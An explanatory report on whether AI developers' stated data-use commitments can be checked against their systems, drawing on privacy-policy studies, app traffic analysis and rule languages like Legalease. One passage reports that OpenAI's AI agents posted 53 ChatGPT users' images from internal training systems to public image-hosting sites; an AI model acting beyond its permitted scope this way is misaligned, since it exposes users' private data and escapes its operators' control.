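# Checking AI developers' data-use commitments against their running systems

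## What do AI developers say they do with user data, and what would it take to check?

People give AI chatbots a lot of personal material, including questions about illness and money, photographs, contracts and computer code. The companies that run the chatbots publish statements about how they collect this material, what they use it for, how long they keep it and who sees it. These statements are data-use commitments, or commitments for short. A commitment may appear in a company's main privacy policy, a help-centre article, a contract with a business customer or a notice on the chat screen.

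Anyone can read these statements, but finding out whether a company's systems follow them takes what software engineers call a conformance check, a test of whether a system's behaviour satisfies a stated rule. Engineers have run such checks on phone apps and websites for years. Chatbots are harder to check because a developer may use the data to train a model, and a trained model contains no searchable list of records.

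### Kinds of commitment

Commitments fall into six kinds, according to what happens to the data. The first kind covers what the developer collects. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists prompts, uploaded files, images, audio and video, along with device details, approximate location and, in some cases, information from advertisers about purchases. The second covers whether the developer uses chats to build or improve its models. The third covers the purposes for which it uses data. The principle of purpose limitation, recognised in privacy law and practice, allows a company to use data only for the purposes it has stated, but these can be broad. In the July version of its privacy page for the Gemini chatbot, Google (2026) lists providing, improving and personalising its services and developing new ones, and extends all of these uses to the AI models behind them.

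The fourth kind covers retention and deletion, meaning how long the company keeps data and what it does when a user presses "delete". The fifth covers sharing. OpenAI's list of recipients includes vendors, affiliated companies, government authorities and the administrators of a business account. The last kind covers whether employees or contractors review chats, and under what conditions.

### What the published policies contain

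King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the policies of six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They read 28 documents, most in their May 2025 versions, and coded them by hand using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. They concluded that all six developers appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon was thinner, because its written policies did not mention the subject and the team relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. They found no clear way to opt out at Amazon or Meta. They classed Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, but added that all six appear to keep at least some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality assessment. Developers generally left business customers' data out of training unless those customers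 opted in.

The study examined only documents, so it cannot show whether any company did what it had written. The researchers had trouble even establishing what each company had written. They needed six documents for OpenAI alone, and for nearly every developer they found a secondary page describing practices that the main policy left out.

The documents also change. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 historical versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 providers in five countries. They compared consecutive versions sentence by sentence and extracted 3,463 edits. The policies averaged 3,346 words, about 54% more than a 2019 baseline for ordinary software, though some of that gap may be because privacy policies in general grew longer over those six years. In 2025 about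 three quarters of sentences contained at least one vague word, such as "might" or "sometimes". Counting words from a list is a crude measure because it can flag hedged sentences that are still testable and miss confident ones that are unclear.

Most of the edits concerned what providers collect from users and what they tell people in particular regions. Providers often revised their policies when they launched a product. They also made changes after regulators acted, usually with a delay. OpenAI, for example, added explanations of its legal basis and of model training a month after Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023. These matches in timing are only correlations. Some of the smallest edits matter most for checking what developers do. OpenAI deleted "may" from a sentence about aggregating personal data in its European policy, which turned a possibility into a commitment, and later restored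 the word. Mistral, a French developer, deleted a statement that it made "commercially reasonable efforts" to de-identify data before training on it.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, made a much larger change in August 2025. King and colleagues record that its policy had been to train on a consumer's chats only if the person had "explicitly opted in". In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, Anthropic asked users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users could put off the decision until 8 October 2025, after which they had to make it to keep using Claude. Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice, while King and colleagues class it as a switch to training by default with an opt-out.

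Anthropic changed its retention periods at the same time. It would keep chats for five years if the user allowed training, and for 30 days otherwise. The period for feedback, such as a thumbs-up on an answer, apparently became shorter, since the earlier rule in Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit* was ten years. The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats, so a chat last used in July 2025 stayed under the old terms but moved to the new ones if the user resumed it in November. Checking the commitment would require the date of each chat's last activity, the user's setting at that time, and the right version of the policy.

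In late 2026, most major chatbots still trained on consumer conversations unless the user objected, according to Barrett (2026) in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. Opting out may be rare. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had done so. Developers' opt-out terms also differ on older conversations. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that opting out keeps new conversations out of training, but doesn't mention older ones. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that switching the setting off also excludes earlier chats from future training, but doesn't remove them from training runs already in progress or models already trained.

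Google's relevant setting is called Keep Activity. The anoni.net community (2026), in *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats*, checked Google's help pages on 8 November and found the setting on by default for adults with personal accounts. With it off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and does not train on them, unless the user sends feedback. Google may keep chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years. Google (2026) also states, in the May version of its Gemini privacy page, that Keep Activity does not govern its processing of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

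### The path of a chat

Following one conversation through a developer's systems helps show where a commitment could fail. Companies publish few details about these systems, so this account is simplified. The user types into an app, which sends the text to the developer's servers. The servers return an answer and log the exchange with the account and the time. Scheduled programs copy the logs into a warehouse, a large store that many teams in the company can query. Other programs select chats from the warehouse, clean them and assemble a training set. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model better predicts text like that in the set. Finally, the developer deploys the model to answer other people.

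Along the way, backup systems copy the log, safety classifiers (programs that score chats for signs of misuse) read it, and some chats go to human reviewers or outside vendors. If a user has opted out, a record of that choice has to stay attached to every copy. One program that drops the record, even by accident, is enough to break the commitment.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software, had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. The incident gave outsiders an unusual look at how the company prepares user data for training. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI first removes account details, then runs a filter that strips out names, contact details and account numbers. OpenAI said that it could not link the images back to accounts.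 This protects users, but it also prevents a checker from tracing their data. If one of those users later deletes the original chat, no one can find the copy by looking up the account. OpenAI's privacy policy exempts such copies from deletion.

The agents had sent the images out of OpenAI's internal training and testing systems. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the images came from people who had not opted out of training. By OpenAI's account, then, the company had honored opt-outs, and a check of that commitment alone would have found no violation even while users' images were on public servers.

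### Three commitments to check

A check needs a precise statement, a view of the system, and a method for comparing the two. Published wording often falls short on the first. Here are three invented commitments, each close to something that developers publish:

- (T) Chats of users who opt out are not used to train models.
- (D) Deleted chats are erased within 30 days.
- (P) Business customers' data is used only to provide the service.

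They look clear enough. But which models does T cover? A reader probably thinks of the chatbot, yet developers also train safety classifiers. Anthropic reserves the right to use conversations that its systems have flagged for safety review, "including training models for use by our Safeguards team", as it explains in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. That exception does not depend on the user's training setting. Ratings are another problem. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Evaluation is harder still. Suppose that a developer tests two candidate models on opted-out chats and releases the one that scores better. It has trained nothing on those chats, but they have shaped the product. OpenAI's own wording varies on this point. For business data, one of its help pages excludes "training" by default,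 while on another page, about sharing API data, OpenAI excludes use "to improve our models", which would seem to rule out the two-model test as well. (An API is the interface through which a customer's own software sends requests to a model.)

To check D, one must first settle when the deletion period starts and which copies it covers. When a consumer deletes a Claude conversation, Anthropic counts 30 days from the deletion. For businesses using its API, the period starts automatically when the company receives or generates the text, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Read strictly, D covers backups, text already in a training set and data derived from the chat. Actual policies are looser. If Anthropic's systems flag a consumer's chat as a violation of its usage rules, the company may keep the text for two years and the safety scores for seven. D doesn't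 specify whether those scores count as part of the chat, so a checker has to settle that before searching for anything.

P is the most demanding of the three because the word "only" means a checker has to account for every use of the data, whereas testing T requires ruling out just one. Much then depends on what counts as providing the service. Billing surely does, repairing faults probably does, and scanning for misuse perhaps does. Whether scanning justifies keeping data has been disputed. Some business customers had agreements under which Anthropic kept none of their data. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required even those customers to accept 30 days of retention if they wanted its most capable models. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In August OpenAI previewed a system that would do safety checks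 without keeping customer data. A day later, Anthropic announced that customers could hold the 30 days of data in their own cloud storage, as reported in 新智元's *OpenAI官宣：你的数据一字不留！* (2026). Someone who thinks misuse detection is part of the service will find P compatible with all of this, but a customer who thinks it serves the developer or the public will not.

It is also unclear who counts as a business customer. An employee who uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, through a personal Pro account falls under the consumer terms, even when the code belongs to the employer.

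### Who does the checking

How much of the system a checker can see depends on who the checker is. A developer's own staff can see the most, because they can read the source code, query the warehouse and inspect training sets. To test D, they could take deletion requests more than 30 days old and search every store for the identifiers of the deleted chats. A match means either a violation or a permitted exception. Finding no match shows less, because the search would miss copies in stores they didn't search and copies that no longer carry an identifier. The weakness of this arrangement is that the staff work for the company they are checking.

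An admitted auditor, an outside person or firm that the developer lets in, could repeat the same search on a sample of requests and has less reason than the developer to overlook a bad result. But the developer usually decides which systems the auditor sees, so the audit will miss any warehouse left out of the inventory. The auditor can also test the developer's records against the systems themselves. OpenAI, for example, keeps a record of each deletion request so that it can verify its own compliance, and Anthropic records every instance of human access to the retained business data in a log that it says reviewers cannot alter. Without such a test, these records show only that someone asked for a deletion or that a reviewer opened a file by the approved route.

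Everyone else is an outsider, including users, journalists and most academic researchers. Outsiders can read the policies, as King and colleagues did, record what an app sends from their own devices, and question the finished model. A regulator starts with the same access, but the law may let it demand more. Outsiders can hardly check D, because a deleted chat disappears from the screen whether or not the company has erased it. T is slightly easier to check, because training on a chat can change the model's answers, which outsiders can see.

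## How often do privacy policies and software disagree, and why?

Outsiders can learn much more about ordinary apps. A phone app runs on a device the researcher owns, so the researcher can record what data the app sends and where, then compare that with the developer's privacy policy. Research groups have made this comparison many times, mostly on Android phones, and nearly always found mismatches. The number they found depends a good deal on how they made the comparison.

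### Comparing an app with its policy

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2020) describes PoliCheck, a tool that checks an app's written privacy policy against its observed network messages. PoliCheck reduces both to short lists of facts and then matches the lists.

PoliCheck first analyses the policy with an earlier program, which Andow, Mahmud and colleagues presented in *PolicyLint* (2019). PolicyLint analyses the grammar of each sentence about collecting or sharing data and extracts a tuple, an ordered list of who acts, what they do, which data is involved and who receives it. For example, "We will share your personal information with advertisers" becomes (we, share, personal information, advertisers). PoliCheck then simplifies the tuple to the recipient, the data type and whether the recipient collects that data. A company has to hold data before it can share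 it, so the example yields two statements, one that the developer collects personal information and one that advertisers do.

The next step is to find out what the app sends. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can pick up code that never runs. It also can't show what some advertising libraries will collect, because they get those instructions from a server. Dynamic analysis observes the app while it runs, so every flow it finds occurred, but it misses any feature that the test didn't reach. Andow and colleagues chose dynamic analysis, using data from AppCensus, a service that runs apps on a version of Android modified to log each sensitive value an app reads, such as the phone's serial number. One program operates the app while another intercepts and decrypts its traffic. AppCensus then searches the traffic for the logged values, including encoded or hashed versions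 of them. A typical result is that the app sent an advertising identifier to cdp.cloud.unity3d.com.

Policies rarely mention web addresses, so PoliCheck has to match addresses to company names. The researchers compiled a list of domains belonging to advertising and analytics companies, which links the address above to "Unity", a company that makes software for building games. They also used two ontologies, which group specific terms under broader ones. One lists an advertising identifier as a kind of device identifier, and the other lists AdMob as a kind of advertiser. PolicyLint had extracted many of these relations from phrases in the policies like "demographic information, such as your age and gender".

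Finally, PoliCheck gathers every statement whose terms match or include the flow's data type and recipient. It gives one of five verdicts:

- **Clear:** a statement names the exact data type and the exact recipient.
- **Vague:** a statement covers the flow, but only in broader terms.
- **Omitted:** no statement covers the flow.
- **Incorrect:** the developer denies that the flow happens.
- **Ambiguous:** statements about the flow contradict each other.

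Clear and vague disclosures count as consistent with the policy, and the other three as inconsistent.

Whether a policy covers a data flow depends partly on who receives the data. An emoji keyboard with over 50 million downloads sent users' phone numbers and device identifiers to Avazu, an advertising company. Its policy disclosed that the developer recorded device identifiers, and earlier tools that ignored recipients would have accepted this as covering Avazu too. When Andow and colleagues switched off PoliCheck's handling of recipients and denials, it wrongly accepted at least one flow as consistent with the policy in 38.4% of the apps they studied.

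### How one vague term can decide the verdict

Suppose a game sends a phone's advertising identifier, a number that lets advertisers recognise the device, to an analytics company. The game's policy contains the sentence "We share usage information with analytics providers." One reader might take "usage information" to mean only levels completed and minutes played, while another might include the identifier, since the analytics company needs it to tell one player's records from another's. PoliCheck can't determine which reading is right by observing the app. The answer depends on where the people who built the ontology put the identifier.

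Now add a second sentence to the policy: "We do not share personal information with third parties." Suppose that the ontology counts the identifier as personal information, as Andow and colleagues did in their study. There are then four possible verdicts on the same flow:

| Policy text | Identifier counts as usage information | Identifier does not |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence only | Vague (consistent) | Omitted (inconsistent) |
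| Both sentences | Ambiguous (inconsistent) | Incorrect (inconsistent) |

PoliCheck also scores how vague a matching statement is. It counts the steps up the ontology from the flow's term to the policy's term, then divides by the number of steps from the flow's term through the policy's term to the top. If the identifier is one step below "usage information", which is one step below the top term "information", a policy that mentions "usage information" scores 1/2 and one that mentions only "information" scores 1. The score helps an analyst rank vague statements, but someone must first place the identifier under "usage information".

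PolicyLint avoids part of the problem by discarding apparent contradictions between "usage information" and "personal information", because it cannot rely on the relation between the two terms. AI developers' commitments raise the same difficulty. Whether a safety score is part of a deleted chat depends on what the terms cover, which can't be determined from traffic.

### How often they disagree

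Andow and colleagues ran PoliCheck on 13,796 Android apps and 45,603 data flows. They found at least one omitted or incorrect disclosure in 42.4% of the apps. Policies clearly disclosed about 0.5% of the flows. Of the 42,592 flows to third parties, meaning companies other than the app's developer, seven had a clear disclosure. Policies described more than half of the third-party flows in vague terms.

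The 42.4% figure is easy to misread. The researchers had started with roughly 45,000 apps and dropped 23,488 for which AppCensus had reported no flows, so this is not a rate for Android apps in general. PoliCheck also makes mistakes. In a hand check of 153 flows its verdict was right for 139, or 91%, but for omitted disclosures it was right for only 18 of 25. Omitted flows outnumbered incorrect ones by more than seven to one, so the headline rests mainly on the verdict that PoliCheck gets wrong most often. (The paper gives two totals for omitted flows, 12,592 in a table and 14,409 in the text. Only the larger one adds up with the text's other categories to 45,603.)

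Many of the errors came from policies that spread a disclosure over several sentences. For example, PoliCheck counted 17 omitted disclosures for the game Ant Smasher. When the researchers read the policy by hand, they found a passage about "other sorts of information arising from your device" that might cover them, but thought a legal expert would have to decide. They write that "up to" 42.4% of apps have a problem, and it seems right to treat that figure as an upper bound.

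*OVRseen* (Trimananda, Le and colleagues, 2021) adapted PoliCheck for virtual-reality apps on the Oculus Quest 2 headset. The team used each of 140 apps by hand for seven minutes and recorded 1,135 data flows, which included data on players' movements and the area they played in. Of these flows, 776 (68%) were not properly disclosed, and nearly all of those were omissions. The team treated the 38 apps with no valid English policy as having empty policies, so every flow from them counted as an omission. In a manual check of the apps that had policies, 77% of the flows the tool had marked as inconsistent were inconsistent, and the tool had caught 94% of the inconsistent flows.

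When the team repeated the comparison, adding the Oculus and Unity policies to each app's own where they applied, 74% of flows were consistent. Most of the missing information was already public, but in documents that the app developers had usually not referred to. A player who read the game's entire policy would therefore not learn where the data goes. AI developers' commitments are similarly scattered across documents, so a checker who leaves out one page may report a violation when another page permits the practice, or may miss a promise.

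Other studies have found quite different percentages. *MAPS* (Zimmeck, Story and colleagues, 2019) compared policies with the code of 1,035,853 Android apps. Many apps had no policy, and 12.1% had at least one potential compliance problem involving location. *PurPliance* (Bui and colleagues, 2021) also compared the purposes for which apps use data, and found inconsistencies in 69.66% of about 23,100 apps. Averaging these figures would be a mistake, because some count apps and others count flows, and a check that covers more things will find more mismatches. For example, an app might truthfully disclose that it sends location to another company but give the wrong reason. PoliCheck would pass that app, but a check on purposes could catch the error.

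Purposes are also hard to observe. Trimananda and colleagues found that 69% of the data flows whose purposes they could analyse served purposes unrelated to an app's core functions, such as advertising and analytics. They took the purposes from the policies and used the type of destination as supporting evidence. Data sent to an analytics company is probably used for analytics, but it could have other uses too. Checking a promise to use business customers' data only to provide the service would require ruling out those other uses.

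In *SoK*, Pan, LaChance and colleagues (2026) reviewed 290 papers published between 2010 and 2025 on privacy documents. Sixty-two examined mismatches between software and policies, and most of these concerned mobile apps, particularly on Android. Android's code is open, its permission system gives researchers a structured way to monitor access to data, and good analysis tools exist for it. Only three papers examined apps for iOS, Apple's closed system. Mismatches were common on all the platforms studied. The studies are not fully independent. OVRseen builds on PoliCheck, which builds on PolicyLint, so a weakness in how PolicyLint analyzes sentences affects all three.

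### Chatbots and other AI products

Researchers have studied AI products much less. Pan and colleagues list AI-based applications among those harder to analyse, because their code is often closed and researchers lack standard tools for them. They mention a study in which Ragab and colleagues asked romantic chatbots about privacy, then compared the answers with the apps' policies.

This design can show that a company gives its users conflicting information, but it is weak evidence of what the company does with their data. A chatbot composes its answer from its training and the developer's instructions. It can't look up whether anyone has copied, reviewed or deleted a conversation unless the developer has connected it to the relevant records. It might repeat an old version of the policy or describe what companies typically do. Rewording the question may also change the answer. If the answer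 conflicts with the policy, at least one of them is wrong, but it isn't clear which. If they agree, the chatbot may simply be repeating the policy.

Recording network traffic would be more informative. A researcher could type an unusual phrase into a chatbot's phone app and search the outgoing traffic for it, to see whether the app sends any of the conversation to an advertiser. The same test would work for a browser assistant, which may read the page a user has open. If a custom chatbot calls another company's service from the developer's servers, traffic recorded on the phone would not show what those servers send to the other company.

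PoliCheck would need new data categories to check AI developers' commitments. It tracked items such as email addresses and serial numbers, which have one value on a given phone, but a single conversation can contain a diagnosis, a salary and a friend's address. Pan and colleagues therefore caution against treating "chat history" as a single category.

Even with a better vocabulary, PoliCheck would probably pass the most important flow, in which the app sends the user's prompt to the developer. The developer's policy lists prompts among the data it collects, so PoliCheck would record a clear disclosure. This checks a commitment about collection but doesn't test commitments about training, retention or human review.

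### Policies that contradict themselves

Sometimes a researcher can find a problem from the policy text alone. PolicyLint was originally built to find contradictions within a single policy. Andow and colleagues applied it to the policies of 11,430 popular Android apps and found contradictions in 14.2% of them. They checked 510 of the contradictions by hand and judged 14 to be errors, a precision of 97.3%. This check does not measure how many contradictions PolicyLint missed.

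In a typical case, a recipe app's developer wrote in its policy, "We do not collect personally identifiable information from our users," and later wrote that it might collect their email addresses. PolicyLint classifies a broad denial followed by a specific admission as a logical contradiction, and a broad admission with a specific denial as a narrowing definition. For example, "We collect personal information" and "we do not collect your name" can both be true, although a reader has to find both sentences to understand either properly.

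Some developers tried to avoid the problem by defining personal data more narrowly. Three policies from one maker of apps for small children had users confirm that their email address "is not a personal data". Other contradictions came from templates. The researchers traced 59 contradictory policies to three templates, some of them apparently from services that generate policies automatically. They also emailed the companies responsible for the contradictions they had checked, and received replies to 11 of the 244 emails that were delivered. Three companies corrected their policies, and two of those explained that the contradictory text was left over from an earlier version.

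AI developers' training commitments can have the same structure, such as when an opt-out has an exception for rated answers. PolicyLint would need changes to find this. Its rules cover collecting and sharing but not training, and it reads one document at a time, while the exception may be on a separate help page.

Some contradictions are looser, such as when a company promises not to sell personal information but also describes giving identifiers to advertising partners. Whether these conflict depends on what counts as a sale. In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) used a panel of three language models to look for promises that a company's stated practices undermine. By majority vote, the panel flagged 15 of 123 website policies from 2026 (12.2%) as containing at least one such promise. The share rose to 20.3% when Brackin repeated the analysis with different models and looser filtering. No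 human experts checked the panel's verdicts, so it is better to treat the flagged policies as candidates for a lawyer to read than to treat the percentages as measured rates.

### Why the mismatches arise

The traffic studies suggest that outside components are a source of these disagreements. Developers usually add ready-made packages for advertising, crash reports or payments, and those packages may send data to the companies that made them. In PoliCheck's results, developers did not disclose about 7% of the flows to their own servers but a third of those to third parties. Unity alone received 66% of the flows in the virtual-reality study. Story, Zimmeck and colleagues (2019), writing about the language analysis behind MAPS, also found that potential problems involving third parties were particularly common.

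Network traffic cannot show whether a developer knew about these flows and, if so, why the policy left them out. *From Lines of Code to Lines of Policy?* (Saha, Stäcker and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 software developers working in Germany, the UK, Italy, Poland and Portugal. The interviews averaged about 55 minutes and covered how the developers' teams write policies and keep them up to date.

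Language was one difficulty. Lawyers write requirements that programmers have to turn into tasks, and programmers have to explain their systems to lawyers who may not know the technical terms. One team wrote a glossary with its compliance staff to explain phrases such as "encryption at rest". Several developers said lawyers became involved late or were hard to reach.

Maintenance was another problem, because teams usually had no routine for checking that a policy still matched the software after they had written it. Updates depended on an audit, or on a developer noticing a change and telling someone. A developer at a large property company said they had to take new tools to the legal team personally, and believed that some would otherwise have gone live without review. The same developer sometimes asked ChatGPT to summarise an outside tool's privacy policy and look for problems.

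Saha and colleagues also describe "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation takes more care to make its policy look right from outside than to make its software match it. One interviewee thought the company's lawyers cared mainly about "protecting the business, not protecting the user". Participants also mentioned deliberately broad wording. Tools like PoliCheck class a vague disclosure as consistent, so a legal team can improve its company's result by replacing "advertising identifier" with "information", even though users then learn less.

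Fifteen interviews can show that these things happen and how, but not how common they are or what share of mismatches each one causes. The researchers chose people who already knew their software needed a privacy policy, and four of the 15 came through the research team's own contacts. The study includes the developers' complaints about lawyers but no lawyers' replies. None of the participants listed AI models as their main product, so applying the findings to a large AI company takes some guesswork. A company with a big privacy team may have better routines, but it also has more systems to keep track of.

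Some experiences were better. A developer of personnel software described following data through every part of a system, including its databases and reports, to prove to a client that it met a privacy requirement. This took a lot of work and was possible only because the developer had access to the whole system.

### What happens after the data leaves the device

Andow and colleagues found 622 apps that sent nothing to third parties from the phone during testing, but the policies of 249 of them allowed sharing with third parties. Those developers could have received the data on their own servers and passed it on from there. Recording the phone's traffic would not reveal this, no matter how long the test lasted.

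For a chatbot, nearly all the processing that matters happens on the server. If one user has opted out of training and another hasn't, both phones still send a prompt and receive an answer. A researcher monitoring the traffic may also see the app send the opt-out setting to the developer, which confirms that the switch does something. But the program that selects chats for training runs later, on the company's machines, and produces no traffic on either phone. The same is true of the process that erases deleted chats. To check either, someone would have to inspect the company's data pipelines.

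## How is a written commitment turned into a rule a computer can check?

Inspecting data pipelines by hand is slow. *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems*, by Sen, Guha and colleagues, describes how large companies usually check compliance. Lawyers write the policy, privacy specialists in each product team interpret it, developers write the code, and auditors later ask the developers whether the code still complies. Each step can take weeks, partly because it is hard to find the right people to ask.

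To automate these checks, someone has to write the commitment in a form that software can evaluate. Engineers call this policy-as-code. They keep the rules, like the rest of their code, in files under version control, which records every change and who made it.

### Rule files and policy engines

A program called a policy engine reads the rule file. Before other software acts, it sends the engine a structured description of the action, and the engine checks the description against the rules and returns an answer such as "allow" or "deny". Opdebeeck, Alfadel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Policy as Code Adoption, Purpose, and Maintenance*, found that online sources mention Open Policy Agent far more than any other policy engine. It has existed since 2016 and handles many kinds of rules, which developers write in a language called Rego. In a typical use, a company wants its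 servers to run only software from its own internal store. When someone submits a program, the engine looks up where each component came from and rejects the submission if any came from elsewhere.

The same engine could evaluate a data-use rule. Here is an invented one for commitment T, that chats of users who opt out are not used to train models:

```
deny if {
    input.purpose == "train_model"
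    input.data_label == "chat_opted_out"
}
```

Before a job reads any data, it sends its purpose and the data's label to the engine. If both lines match, the engine returns "deny", and the software that controls access to the data has to enforce that decision. Developers also write tests for the rule, which run automatically whenever anyone changes the code. One test might submit a training job with opted-out chats and pass only if the engine denies it. Another might submit permitted chats and pass only if the job is allowed, which would catch a rule that blocks everything.

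Opdebeeck and colleagues studied 10,560 rule files from 499 open-source projects. In a sample of 70 projects, about a third ran their checks when someone submitted software to a cluster of servers, and about a fifth ran them on each code change. Another fifth ran them in response to events in the running system, such as access requests. The researchers sorted the policies into 12 categories, and three of these (cloud services, virtual machines and containers, and security) made up 77% of the policies they could classify. None of the 12 was about how a company uses personal data. Private companies may have such rules, but the study covered only open-source projects.

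Rule files seem to need little upkeep. In the median project, 2.5% of code changes after the first rule file touched a rule file, and a quarter of the developers had edited one. Getting started is harder. Opdebeeck and colleagues cite an industry survey in which practitioners struggled to convert their existing ways of enforcing rules, and some didn't know the tools existed. Of the changes the researchers examined, 21.2% made a policy stricter and 16.3% loosened one. If an AI developer kept its data-use rules this way, an auditor could look up when a rule was loosened and compare that date with the date of the public announcement.

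### Checking what developers declare

Fides, an open-source tool, applies this approach to personal data. For each system, developers write a short file that states what data the system handles, what it does with the data and whether the data identifies people. Before release, Fides compares this file with the company's rules.

In a tutorial, Ethyca, the company that makes Fides, gives the example of an online shop that wants to add Google Analytics, which measures how visitors use a site. One of the shop's rules forbids using identifiable data for anything beyond the app's basic functions. The developer declares in a file that the analytics system will derive visitors' locations from their IP addresses, in identifiable form, to improve the app, so the check fails. The developer then sets up the analytics system to pseudonymise the addresses and edits the file to match, and the check passes.

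The check would also have passed if the developer had edited only the file. Ethyca acknowledges this, writing that "it's not enough to change the annotations alone". The check can catch mistakes by an honest developer who has overlooked a rule, which is probably the common case. But because it examines only declarations, it can't detect a wrong declaration or a system that nobody declared.

Other tools examine the code itself. *The Good, the Bad, and the (Un)Usable* (Díaz Ferreyra, Khelifi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 studies of "privacy as code" tools, 11 of which analysed code for privacy problems. Developers usually still had to mark by hand which variables held personal data and which operations could leak it. The tools also raised many false alarms about data flows that weren't sensitive, and someone had to sort through them. Only one study tested whether people could use the tool,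 and only one compared its results with commercial alternatives. Researchers had no standard test data, so it is hard to tell which tool is best. The reviewers concluded that these tools cannot guarantee full compliance on their own.

### Legalease

Sen and colleagues designed a language called Legalease for the people who interpret privacy policies, most of whom are not programmers. The researchers used it at Microsoft to check the systems behind the Bing search engine.

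A Legalease policy consists of nested ALLOW and DENY clauses. Each clause can have exceptions of the opposite kind, which can have their own exceptions. An exception changes only the clause directly around it, which makes the effect of an edit easier to predict.

Clauses describe data and its uses through attributes. The Bing version had four: the type of data, the purpose of the use, the place of storage, and the role of the person with access. The possible values of each attribute form a lattice, which orders terms from narrow to broad and gives any two terms a closest broader term and a closest narrower term in common. For example, "IP address" comes under both "unique identifier" and "location". If two terms don't overlap, the only narrower term they share is the empty term at the bottom, written ⊥. A clause that mentions a term also covers every term below it.

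Data types can also have a suffix, which Sen and colleagues call a typestate, that records what has happened to the data. For example, IPAddress:Truncated is an address with its last part removed, and it ranks below IPAddress. Other suffixes mark data that is encrypted, past its retention date, or from a user who has opted out.

Here is their encoding of the promise "full IP address will not be used for advertising":

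```
DENY DataType IPAddress
     UseForPurpose Advertising
EXCEPT
  ALLOW DataType IPAddress:Truncated
```

A checker applies the policy to a data-flow graph, a map whose nodes are programs, data stores and people, with arrows showing where data goes. Each node has labels for the four attributes. At Bing, a companion system called Grok supplied them. Call a node's labels T_G and a clause's values T_C. If a clause leaves out an attribute, the checker takes it to mean every value. The two kinds of clause then work as follows:

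- **ALLOW** permits a node if all its labels fall within the clause's values (T_G ⊑ T_C) and none of the exceptions denies it. Otherwise it denies the node.
- **DENY** applies to a node if the labels and the clause overlap on every attribute, meaning that T_G ⊓ T_C does not contain ⊥. It then denies the node unless one of the exceptions allows the overlapping part. If the clause does not apply, it allows the node.

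The checker denies an advertising program that reads full IP addresses. The program's labels overlap with the DENY clause on both data type and purpose, so the clause applies. The exception does not apply, because a full address is not below IPAddress:Truncated. If the program read only truncated addresses, the exception would allow it. A program that reads full addresses to detect abuse passes because abuse detection and advertising don't overlap in the lattice, so the DENY clause never applies.

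In this notation, a DENY clause that lists two data types forbids a program from using them together, but not from using either one alone. Sen and colleagues needed this for promises such as keeping IP addresses apart from account information. They also proved that every node gets exactly one verdict, so a policy can't both allow and deny the same program.

To see whether the intended users could write Legalease, Sen and colleagues recruited 12 Microsoft employees, most of them privacy specialists with little coding experience. The participants read a one-page introduction and then encoded nine clauses from a real privacy policy. This took 14.3 minutes on average, and their answers averaged 4.65 out of 5 for correctness. The result is encouraging, but the group was small and came from one company. The participants also chose from lists of lattice terms the researchers had prepared, so the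 study didn't test whether they would have agreed on what each term covers, only whether they could write the notation.

Sen and colleagues also encoded the parts of Bing's and Google's October 2013 policies that dealt with storing and using data on the companies' servers. They left out promises about matters such as managing cookies and securing connections. Most clauses closely matched a sentence or phrase of the English, but some left out details that the program has to supply. For example, Bing promised to remove entire IP addresses after six months. The rule for this, `DENY DataType IPaddress:Expired`, does not include the six-month limit, so whoever writes the program that attaches the "expired" suffix has to set it correctly.

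### Encoding commitment T

Commitment T is a single short sentence, but encoding it in Legalease takes several decisions. This version includes two exceptions that developers publish on other pages:

```
1  ALLOW
2  EXCEPT
3    DENY DataType Chat:OptOut
4         UseForPurpose TrainModel
5    EXCEPT
6      ALLOW DataType Chat:OptOutFlagged
7            UseForPurpose TrainSafetyModel
8      ALLOW DataType Chat:OptOutRated
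```

Lines 1 and 2 allow everything that a later line doesn't forbid. This suits T, which rules out one use. Commitment P, that business customers' data is used only to provide the service, needs the opposite default. It would be written as `DENY DataType BusinessData EXCEPT ALLOW UseForPurpose ProvideService`, and the checker would then deny any job that used this data for another purpose.

For line 3, the author has to decide what counts as a chat. Prompts and answers surely do. Uploaded files, voice recordings, safety scores and the notes a chatbot keeps about a user are less clear. The author needs to place each of these, along with copies from which the developer has removed names, either under "Chat" in the lattice or outside it. Line 3 does not cover anything placed outside "Chat".

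Applying the same line also requires determining who has opted out and when. If someone chats in May and opts out in June, the label might or might not apply to the May chat. OpenAI's and Anthropic's opt-out terms differ on older conversations, so the two companies would need different labelling programs for the same line of Legalease.

**Line 4** forbids only what comes under TrainModel, which here includes training the chatbot and training safety classifiers. Comparing two finished models on opted-out chats falls under a separate purpose, Evaluate, so the rule permits it. To forbid the comparison too, the rule's author could group TrainModel and Evaluate under a broader term, ImproveModel, and use that term in line 4.

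Lines 5 to 8 allow safety teams to train on flagged chats and allow any training on chats that the user has rated. T mentions neither exception. Without these lines, the checker will report violations for training that the developer's other documents permit, but including them means the rule no longer matches the sentence that most users have read.

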